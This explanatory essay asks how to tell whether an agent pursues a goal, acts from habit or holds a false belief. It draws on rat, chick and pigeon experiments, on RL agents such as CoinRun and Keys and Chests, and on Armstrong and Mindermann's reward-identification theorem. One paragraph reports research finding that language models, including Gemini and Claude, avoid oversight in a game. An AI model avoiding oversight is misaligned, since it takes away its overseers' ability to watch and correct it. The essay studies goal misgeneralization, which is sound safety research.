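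Kenton and colleagues build a test of this kind into their method for identifying what an agent values. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares steps left or right on ice. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse landed on the side it didn't choose with probability 0.75, going right would succeed with probability 0.3, and a mouse that knew this would go left.

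The mouse adjusts to the ice, which shows that it cares where it lands. To find out whether it cares about this for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese arrive independently of where the mouse lands. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square will keep adjusting. The test works only if the mouse can learn of each change, for instance over many trials. Psychologists have run animal experiments that break the link between an action and its outcome.

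### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from an existing one, an agent earns reward only by opening chests. It picks up any key it comes across, and each key opens one chest and then disappears. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. The test levels reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

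An agent that goes after surplus keys may have come to value them as ends, or it may have the probabilities wrong. For a surplus key, p₁ equals p₀, so an agent that knows this and still goes after the key should value the key itself enough to justify the trip. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. In the ordinary training levels, there is a chest for every key, so an agent can treat all keys as useful without keeping track of the chests. If it does the same in the test, it overestimates p₁ − p₀ for most of the keys and collects them as a means to an end that they can no longer serve.

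The mistake need not reduce an agent's reward by much. In the original experiment, a reward lost only 0.1% of its value for each time step of delay, so a detour of 50 steps made a chest worth about 5% less. An agent whose only goal was to open chests would have lost little reward by gathering all the keys before opening any chests.

Simpler levels might help decide between these explanations. A lack of chests should be easier to detect than a surplus of keys, so an agent that wanted keys only to open chests would be more likely to stop collecting them in a level with no chests. It would also help to know what the agent values about keys, if anything. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted to hold as many keys as possible would avoid chests. The trained agent did open chests, which suggests it was not simply trying to hold keys, though it may have been trying to pick them up.

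In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke the link between getting the key and reaching the goal, for an agent that had a better chance of noticing. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text maze and explained what the key and the door were for. The model collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and in 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door. The drop is good evidence that the model sought the key mostly as a means.

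The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. Of the moves that took the model off the best route, 75% were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, where one might expect about half if it had no preference between the routes. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, the model may not have been pursuing the key for its own sake.

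A similar uncertainty arises in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which compares language models' choices in a game of several rounds with their choices when the current round is the last. A model that avoids oversight only because it might hurt later performance should avoid it less in the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses hardly changed, and Claude models' responses grew stronger. One explanation the paper considers is that training gave the models aversions that don't depend on how much of the game is left. Such an aversion might amount to a terminal goal of avoiding oversight, or it might be a learned reaction that never depended on the consequences of oversight.

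One behaviour in Keys and Chests is hard to classify as seeking keys either as a means or as an end. The top right-hand corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is holding. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these displayed keys and left the remaining chests unopened. It already had the keys, so by Ward and colleagues' test, having them was not its aim. Perhaps it mistook the display for more keys in the maze, or perhaps training had taught it to move towards anything that looked like a key.

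## Responding to a feature without seeking anything

If training only taught the agent in Keys and Chests to move towards anything that looked like a key, the agent was responding to a feature without seeking any outcome. The clearest example is a machine whose program we can read.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and averages the colour of the pixels. If there is enough blue, it stops, fires its laser at the part of the scene that looks blue, and moves on. The program does nothing else. Someone watching would probably say that the robot exists to destroy blue things, and might guess that it was a surgical robot for killing cancer cells marked with blue dye.

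Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time it enters the room, the robot shoots at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. Giving it a human-level intelligence that understands holograms makes no difference, because the program never uses that intelligence. Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things.

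The robot minimizes nothing. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the people who built it. One could still describe the robot as a minimizer by adding exceptions, saying that it minimizes whatever its current visual system registers as blue, apart from holograms, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve.

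A commenter who favoured Powers's theory of control replied that you cannot show that the robot has no goal by reading its program, any more than by learning that it is made of atoms. The commenter argued that where lasers destroy blue objects, the robot keeps their number near zero, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, and that a hologram is just a disturbance the robot cannot overcome. Alexander answered that a robot with the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-shooting robot would not stop the hacker, so the two descriptions lead to different predictions about behaviour. Alexander eventually granted that the robot has a goal in the commenter's sense, but not one that is reflective or independent of context.

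Much of that dispute is about the word "goal". Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a harder problem by imagining a robot that does plan. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers a world with fewer blue cells. This robot would also shoot at the hologram, so we can't tell from that behaviour alone whether a robot has no goal or has a goal and a poor model of the world.

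Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who watched the CoinRun agent jump against the wall, later considered what would follow if the robot had been trained with a reward for blasting blue objects. It would then seem to be a blue-minimizer after all, though a badly designed one. Armstrong proposed an agent that notices when its stated goal coincides with another, such as destroying cancer cells, and asks its programmers which they meant, but stressed that someone would have to design this in. As with the coin agent, the reward alone doesn't show whether the trained robot seeks anything. Alexander could settle that by reading the robot's program, but nobody can yet read a large network in the same way.

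### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

Animal psychologists have a similar problem, since they cannot inspect the program behind a rat's behavior either. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief about the action's result and a desire for that result. They defended this requirement against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Neuroscientists now use similar criteria. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* requires a goal-directed action to depend on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between the action and its outcome.

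An agent that meets both criteria and observes a feature f chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | a, f) U(o)

where o is a possible outcome and, as in the lamp example, P is a probability and U is what something is worth to the agent. A habit is a rule a = h(f), which contains neither the probability nor the worth. An experimenter can therefore change one of these quantities and see whether the action changes.

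Outcome devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth to an animal. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some of the rats lithium chloride injections to make them ill after eating the pellets, until those rats ate fewer of them. Other rats received the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats were later returned to the lever, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

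The lever must deliver nothing during this test. Otherwise a rat might press, get a pellet it now dislikes, and learn to stop, even if its pressing was a habit. In another early experiment, rats had learned to press for sucrose that became available at irregular intervals. After the same kind of devaluation, they ate much less sucrose but pressed as much as before while the lever delivered nothing. Their dislike of sucrose affected their pressing only once the lever delivered sucrose again, when they pressed far less.

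A rat might also press less because it felt unwell or less hungry in general. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual way to control for this. The rat learns two actions for two rewards, such as pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for sucrose solution. It then eats as much as it likes of one reward before choosing between the two actions. If it avoids only the action that had produced that reward, a general loss of appetite can't explain this.

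Contingency degradation changes the probability. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action contributes to an outcome:

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in half of the short periods in which it presses the lever and in none of the others. ΔP is then 0.5. If the experimenter starts giving free pellets in half of the periods without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing is followed by food as often as before, so a response that depended only on being followed by food should survive. An animal that presses in order to get food has no more reason to press, and animals do in fact press less after such a change. (This is the test of breaking the link between a means and its end, applied to the animal's own action.)

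A person may know that an action has become useless and still do it. The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder found that what people did could fail to match what they knew about an action's effect. The criteria require the belief to control the action, so having the belief is not enough.

A failed test doesn't prove that an action is habitual because, as Heyes and Dickinson point out, the experimenter may have failed to change the belief or the desire. Dickinson and Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst altered their actions only if the rats had previously consumed both sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. One would expect a thirsty rat to want the solution more than the pellets, but a rat without that experience might fail the test because it doesn't yet know what the solution is worth when it is thirsty.

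But Heyes and Dickinson also warn against too much caution. People readily explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants, so a theory of real beliefs and desires has to specify when such explanations fail. Evolution makes even mindless behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, so an experimenter has to change the usual consequences of acting to tell mindless behaviour from rational behaviour. The same is true of a network in the situations it was trained on.

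### Food that recedes

Wayne Hershberger reversed those consequences about as thoroughly as one can. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a narrow runway with a food cup from which they had learned to eat. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick started at distance d from the cup and walked a distance x towards it, the gap became

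d + 2x − x = d + x

and so it grew. The chick could reach the cup only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, the gap was d − x/2, and they only had to walk farther than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, chicks succeeded in 99% of trials with the cup alone and 94% with the whole scene. When it moved twice as far as the chick, those rates fell to 35% and 22%. Half of the chicks for whom the whole scene moved twice as far never got beyond the nearest starting position, 7.6 centimetres from the food. When the cup alone moved twice as far, some chicks chased it so fast that they slipped and fell. With the device turned off at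 the end, every group succeeded in at least 96% of trials, so the chicks could reach food when walking had its normal effect.

Hershberger took this as support for Powers's account, in which the chick intends a perception, that of the cup looming larger, and its legs automatically act to produce it. When walking has the opposite effect, the same feedback loop drives the cup away. Heyes and Dickinson draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that a response does not rest on a rational belief about its effects if it persists even when it prevents the outcome.

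Allen and Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied that behaviour under such conditions tends to go in cycles. When approaching fails, the animal starts to withdraw, and when withdrawing succeeds, that success leads it to approach again. They showed this with a pigeon's record of two full cycles in 40 trials. If the animal were just slow to notice that withdrawing works, successful withdrawals should have helped it learn to keep withdrawing.

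The reply is strong for the pigeon, but the chicks' results are less clear. When only the cup moved, each chick got better at reaching it and then worse. These chicks had learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked the right spot, but they began turning towards the food too early, which sent it away again. This could be the cycle that Heyes and Dickinson describe or, as Hershberger thought, a conflict between going to the tape and going to the food.

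One chick in the hardest condition did much better than the others, failing in only 6 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall and stepped sideways, looking above the cup at a piece of glitter tape, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was in front of it. Hershberger interpreted this as using the tape as a sign to stop, not as something to approach. When the chick lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others, though it soon gave up. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria apply to an action, not to the whole animal. This chick had both a flexible way of getting food and a rigid reaction to the sight of the cup, so it would be a mistake to infer from the chasing that it did not want food.

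### Pecking that cancels the food

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the first of the pigeon experiments, in which Brown and Jenkins repeatedly lit a small disc, called a key, just before delivering grain. The pigeons did not have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the lit key at least once in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons in control groups, where the light did not come just before the food, did not reliably peck.

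These pecks did not lose the birds any food, so they are weak evidence that the birds were ignoring consequences. In 1969, Williams and Williams changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, while a bird that did not peck got fed. Pecking now had a ΔP of −1 on the measure above. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a significant amount of food.

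The consequences did affect the birds' pecking, however. When Williams and Williams added a second lit key that had no effect on the food, birds that could not refrain from pecking moved their pecks to it. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared two kinds of trial within the same birds. Pecking a red key cancelled the food. Pecking a white key made no difference, and food came as often on white trials as the bird had earned it on red trials. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it did not eliminate their pecking. Sanabria and colleagues later used a slightly different procedure and found much less persistence. Pecking therefore seems to depend partly on its consequences and partly on something they do not control.

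### When a signal becomes attractive

Rats show what that other part might be. When a signal reliably comes before food, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will arrive. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the signal itself and engage with it more and more eagerly. Both kinds have learned that the signal predicts food, but the signal has also become attractive to the sign-trackers.

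Lesaint and colleagues explain this with two learning systems that jointly choose each action. One plans with a model of what actions lead to. The other gives each feature a value of its own, which it adjusts after each step:

V(f) ← V(f) + α[r + γ max V(f′) − V(f)]

Here V(f) is the value of the feature the animal acted on, r is the reward, and max V(f′) is the value of the most valued feature it meets next. The constant α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets the discount for delay. A light that comes before food gains value in this way, and the system then favours any action directed at the light, regardless of where the action leads.

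Suppose a peck loses the pigeon food worth 1, the light has a learned value of 0.8, and the second system has weight ω in the decision. Pecking then scores 0.8ω − (1 − ω). Refraining scores zero, because in this model a feature adds nothing to the score for holding back from it. Pecking therefore scores higher than refraining if ω is above about 0.56. A bird with a weight of 0.9 will mostly peck and one with a weight of 0.2 mostly won't, although each bird's planning system predicts the loss correctly.

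The model also suggests that experiments may have disagreed because one group of pigeons contained more sign-trackers than another. Lesaint and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand and aimed only to reproduce the general pattern, so its success shows only that such a mixture could explain the birds' behavior.

In sign-tracking, an animal comes to seek a cue, in the sense that it goes to the signal even when that means losing the food. The animal that simply valued being at the lamp would keep going there however often it found no food. But the pigeon in Heyes and Dickinson's record eventually stopped pecking when pecking had cancelled the food on every trial, and started again once the light predicted food again. The light's attraction therefore depends on the food over many trials, even though the bird behaves on any one trial as if it wanted the light.

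### Running the tests on a network

A network whose weights (its adjustable settings) no longer change receives no reward while it plays. If an experimenter replaced CoinRun's reward for the coin with a penalty, the network would behave exactly as before, whatever it had been seeking. Like the rat that has never tried the solution while thirsty, it has had no chance to learn that the outcome's value has changed.

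Devaluation can work on fixed weights if the policy takes in information about what outcomes are worth, as a language model can from its prompt. In the human experiment in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned which of two outcomes they got by tilting a vending machine left or right. The experimenters then told them that one outcome was worth fewer credits and let them choose without feedback. Experimenters could give a language model the same information and choice.

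Devaluing the coin for the CoinRun network would require further training. The experimenter could start the network right next to a coin, penalise it for touching the coin, and then freeze the weights and return it to ordinary levels. If it ran in order to get the coin, it should now run less. But this training might also disrupt running by accident, since the same weights serve many purposes. It would be better to train the network from the start on two actions with two rewards and then devalue only one reward, as with rats.

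Contingency degradation is harder to translate. Arghal and colleagues' maze without a door came close, and it needed no new training because the model's input showed that the key was useless. The CoinRun network has no memory, so it could not detect the change, and more training would not help much. Many algorithms compare each reward with an expected average, and if the reward no longer depends on the action, this comparison does not consistently strengthen or weaken the tendency to run. A small penalty for each move would weaken it, but would eventually eliminate running whether it had been a habit or a way to get the coin. The test makes more sense for a network with memory, which could detect within a single episode that its actions no longer matter.

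The same limit applies to Hershberger's runway. A programmer could easily make the coin recede as the agent approached, without changing the network's weights. But the CoinRun network could not detect the reversal, so it would chase the coin even if the coin were its only goal. If the network were trained further, one could check for the pigeon's cycle, in which each success at holding back makes the agent more likely to approach.

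An agent with fixed weights can be tested for sign-tracking by seeing whether it goes to the signal or the reward, provided that the two were in different places during training. A test that cancels the reward whenever the agent touches the signal would again require memory or more training. The displayed keys in Keys and Chests allow an even simpler test, because they have always been in the top right corner. If the experimenter moved the display to another corner, an agent attracted by the sight of the keys would follow it there, while an agent responding to the place would still go to the top right.

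## Wrong belief or wrong goal: why the same behaviour fits both

Many of these tests work only if the agent updates its beliefs on what the experimenter shows it. In the lamp example, the forager gave up the trip once it learned that there was no food at the lamp. A stubborn forager also wants only food, but its estimate of a 0.9 chance of food at the lamp never changes. Even after the experimenter shows it the empty ground there, the trip is still worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to it, the same as to the lamp seeker. Both animals therefore make the trip, and no evidence about where the food is can distinguish them.

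Other tests might tell the two apart. If the experimenter feeds the stubborn forager until food is worth nothing to it, the trip is worth −2, so the forager stays, while the lamp seeker still goes. But if the lamp seeker likes lamps only when hungry, the two act alike again. Someone defending either explanation can usually adjust it in this way to fit the next test. The adjustments become less and less believable, but the behaviour alone does not rule them out.

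### Probability times value

Economists have a precise version of this problem. In the simplest case, a choice depends on probability times value, so a 0.9 chance of something worth 10 is equivalent to a 0.45 chance of something worth 20. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he did, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth twice as much, she will bet as if the odds of recovery were 2 to 9, although she believes they are 1 to 9. An observer who assumes money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she puts the chance at about 18%.

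In general, if an agent gives an event probability μ and has utilities u₁ if it happens and u₀ if it doesn't, one can credit it with any other probability m between 0 and 1 and rescale the utilities to match:

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₀ = m(μu₁/m) + (1 − m)((1 − μ)u₀/(1 − m))

Every bet has the same expected value under both descriptions, so the agent's bets can't show which one is right. *Identification of misreported beliefs*, an earlier version of the paper (2021), notes that this holds even when a description with constant utilities is available.

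Tsakas's solution is to ask the woman about something in which she has no stake. A doctor predicts that her husband will recover, but there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are noise. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether the doctor was a charlatan, so her bets on that question, made conditionally on each outcome, reveal her real probabilities. Suppose she thinks the doctor is a charlatan with probability 0.2 if her husband recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the only prior belief in his recovery that fits both answers is 10%. The method relies on her updating her beliefs in a known way, whereas the stubborn forager does not update at all.

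### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the difficulty is. They were thinking of machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the basic argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. (Here the reward function describes what the agent wants, not the score it received in training.) The planner holds everything else that affects the agent's decisions, including its skill, its biases and its false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if

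p(R) = π

The stubborn forager has a reward for food and a planner that never revises its estimate, while the lamp seeker has a reward for lamps and a planner that works correctly.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Watching the agent for longer therefore doesn't help identify its reward function, because even knowing what the agent would do in every possible state would not be enough.

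Three compatible pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are especially easy to build. For the coin agent, the first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that runs right regardless, which is close to the habit reading. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever move the agent makes and 0 for any other, and the planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward, so the agent wants to make exactly the moves it makes. The third reverses both signs, so the agent always picks the move it likes least. Reversing both signs works on any other compatible pair too. If a competent coin seeker fits some behaviour, so does an agent that wants to avoid coins and reliably does the opposite of what it wants.

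### Why simplicity does not settle it

Nobody believes in the agent that hates all its own moves. One might think that this is because the story is needlessly complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it isn't. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. From any compatible pair, a short additional program gets the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So, for every compatible pair,

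K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the small cost of those extra steps. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing the signs is also cheap, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

The argument works only if the extra steps are short in the programming language used. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair had a one-character name, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. This doesn't seem a serious weakness, because anyone rigging the language would already have to know which pair was sensible. They also argue that it doesn't help to count running time as well as length, or to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.

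They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Human biases take a lot of information to describe. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim is plausible for people. A CoinRun agent may have fewer quirks, so its sensible pair might be closer in complexity to the degenerate ones, but even if they were equally complex, we could not use simplicity to choose between them.

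A commenter on *Learning human preferences*, a later post on the same problem, objected that separating goals from skills often makes a description shorter. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, for example, their play is much easier to predict from a description that separates what each team wants from how it plays. This is true, and the shortest description of the players' policy would probably use that separation. But the same short description also fits a degenerate pair, in which all of it is labelled "planner" and the reward function is left blank. Searching for the simplest description may well identify the useful parts of an agent without settling which part is the goal.

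### Restricting the planner

One reply is to rule out strange planners by assuming that the agent is rational, or rational apart from random errors, as most work on inferring goals does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work in economics and machine learning. The agent's rewards, its beliefs about what its actions lead to, and how much it discounts the future are all unknown, and behaviour does not determine all three. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate and then estimate their preferences. A study of professional tennis players instead assumed that servers want to win the game and estimated their beliefs about the effect of serving in each direction.

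If we assume the coin agent knows where the coin is, running past it shows that the agent doesn't want the coin, but if we assume the agent wants the coin, the same behaviour shows that it doesn't know where the coin is. Either assumption settles the question in advance, so a restriction on planners is useful here only with separate evidence for it, such as evidence that the agent can detect coins in unusual places.

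### Varying the information

Changing what the agent knows should help distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong goal, because beliefs respond to information and goals mostly don't. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how to recover an agent's beliefs from its behaviour if its goal is already known. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable decides which of them works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and finds the α at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose the agent thinks that treatment A cures 90% of patients when the variable is 1 and none otherwise, and that treatment B cures 60% when it is 0 and none otherwise. It switches when 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α), at α = 0.4, and the experimenter can calculate the ratio of the two believed cure rates from this value.

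If we don't know the agent's goals, the same switch has another possible explanation. An agent that believes both treatments are equally effective, but values a cure by A 1.5 times as much as a cure by the other treatment, also switches at α = 0.4, where 1.5α = 1 − α.

A change that makes a cue worthless is more revealing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's report, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the system aims at true answers and is good at finding them, it will now rely on the other measurements or on how windy the place usually is. That would be strong evidence that it had used the gauge only as a cue. If it keeps answering "no wind", the test is much less informative, because the system may be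 aiming to repeat the report or may not have understood that the gauge is broken.

People seem to make this sort of inference fairly easily, but they bring a lot of knowledge to it. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a person bids €10 more for chocolate after hearing the number 60 and €10 less after hearing 0. This could be a bias, or the person could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. If bidders could choose the number themselves, those who enjoyed matching it would choose 0 so that they could do so and pay less. If the person picked a number at random instead, we could still keep the enjoyment explanation by adding a taste for picking at random. That would seem absurd, but largely because we know what people are like. Nobody has comparable knowledge of trained networks.

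### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing the agent's program would help identify her goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Her program would differ, though. In the first case it estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while in the second it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are bad.

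Anyone reading the program could tell these apart, as long as the part labelled "chance of winning" really estimates that, but a trained network has no such labels. *Learning human preferences* points out that even someone who knew every step of an agent's algorithm could still swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or put nearly everything under one of them. The post suggests requiring that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This rules out many silly labellings, but it would misclassify the stubborn forager's 0.9 as a preference, because that number never changes.

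In a small case, researchers have read a policy and predicted its failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions about the nearby squares. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy had learned to solve that layout rather than to look for the goal in general, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. The tree maps squares directly to moves, so it shows what the agent relies on, but it contains nothing that is obviously a belief or a goal.

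### The coin it may not have recognised

Accounts of the CoinRun result usually mix the two explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to illustrate how models acquire goals that their developers didn't intend. But it describes the cause as drawing incorrect general lessons from the training data, which sounds more like a false belief. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent's capabilities from its goals, and say that these roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding the reward. But they also allow that the agent might not recognise a coin in a new place, which would make its mistake one of perception.

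As a baseline, they calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, since even that agent would sometimes run into the coin by accident. The real agent reached the end of the level without the coin less often than that, even when training had always put the coin at the end. The two rates should have been about the same if displaced coins were invisible to the agent, so it probably registered some of them. The evidence is not very strong, because Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward when they hid the coin from their own agent.

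Even a clear difference would be consistent with both explanations. Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent got the coin slightly more often than the program that only moved right. If the whole gap were due to the agent seeing the coin and going for it, the agent would have done so in about 8% of the levels where it would otherwise have missed. This could be because it wants coins but recognises a displaced one only 8% of the time, or because it always recognises them but wants them only enough to turn aside 8% of the time.

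The agent's critic doesn't settle the question either. The critic is a second output of the network, which learns to predict how much reward is still to come and is used to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions for 950 images with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers describe this as the critic valuing the wrong thing. But at an end wall with no coin, the critic predicts a reward that will not come, so one could just as well call this a false belief. In any case, the policy does not use the critic's predictions during play, and the agent ran straight through the permeable end wall even though the predicted reward was highest just before it.

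A better test would be to put a short piece of the end wall in the middle of a level, off the agent's route, sometimes with a coin beside it and sometimes without. If the agent wants coins but recognises them only next to a wall, it should leave its route for the wall only when there is a coin beside it.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Researchers have examined another apparent preference more closely. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where the line was in the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

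Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the images the agent received. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the network. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. So in many of the original trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because there was no line in its image.

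They then built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, trained over 1,000 agents and ran them for more than 10 million episodes. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

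Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line with either. On a black background, a red line does not show up in the green grid, so an agent that uses only that grid detects the gem but not the line, and goes to the gem. If the line is green, it detects both. An agent that uses only the red grid can detect a red line but not a green one. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, those with a preference split roughly evenly between the two. Which grid an agent used was arbitrary and could change if it was retrained with another seed.

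This explanation is probably incomplete. An agent's preference between the two lines explained only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, less than the researchers expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in only one grid, and expected the problem to disappear. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

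Still, the study shows how easily an agent's inability to detect something, such as the red line, can be mistaken for a preference against it. It also shows that each trained agent has to be examined separately, since the same training produced agents that did equally well at the original task but chose differently afterwards. But the question of wrong belief or wrong goal remains for an agent that follows the green grid, which may be using green brightness as a sign of the line or pursuing green brightness itself.

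### Can a network without memory have beliefs?

The red line is in the network's input image, so an agent that uses only the green grid has the information but doesn't use it, like the stubborn forager looking at the empty ground. The forager could have learned something and didn't, but the CoinRun and maze networks have no memory, so they could not have learned anything during an episode.

If a belief must be something its holder can revise over time, these networks have no beliefs, and their mistake shouldn't be called a wrong belief. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its world, and treat an agent as something that can adopt a new policy when that world changes. These networks keep the same policy, and can't take account of a wind gauge being jammed unless the current image shows it.

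These networks could have beliefs in a more modest sense. In the formula for the lamp, P(s | f) is a rule that assigns estimates to observations, and it doesn't require memory. A network could contain such a rule if some internal quantity tracked the coin's position from image to image, and if changing that quantity made the agent move as though the coin were somewhere else. The internal feature that jbkjr and Langosco found, which picked out coins in ordinary levels but not reliably in new places, might be part of something like this. If it is, the agent's error was that it had no good estimate of where a displaced coin was, and it makes sense to call that error belief-like. If there is no such quantity, the network only maps images to moves, and neither "wrong belief" nor "wrong goal" describes anything in it.

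### Different repairs

A wrong belief and a wrong goal need different repairs. If the maze agent is pursuing the line and goes to the gem only when shrinking the image has erased the line, a shrinking method that keeps the line visible would solve the problem without any change to the agent. If the agent is pursuing yellow things, the same improvement would make the problem slightly worse, because it would also keep the gem visible in the roughly one-fifth of levels where it now disappears, and the agent would find it more often.

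*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses false beliefs in agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. It adds a component that estimates whether a target is feasible. It argues that correcting false estimates reduces both incompetent failures and goal misgeneralization, because the agent is less likely to favour a bad target. This suggests that better beliefs can fix some of what researchers call goal misgeneralization, at least in agents that evaluate their targets separately.

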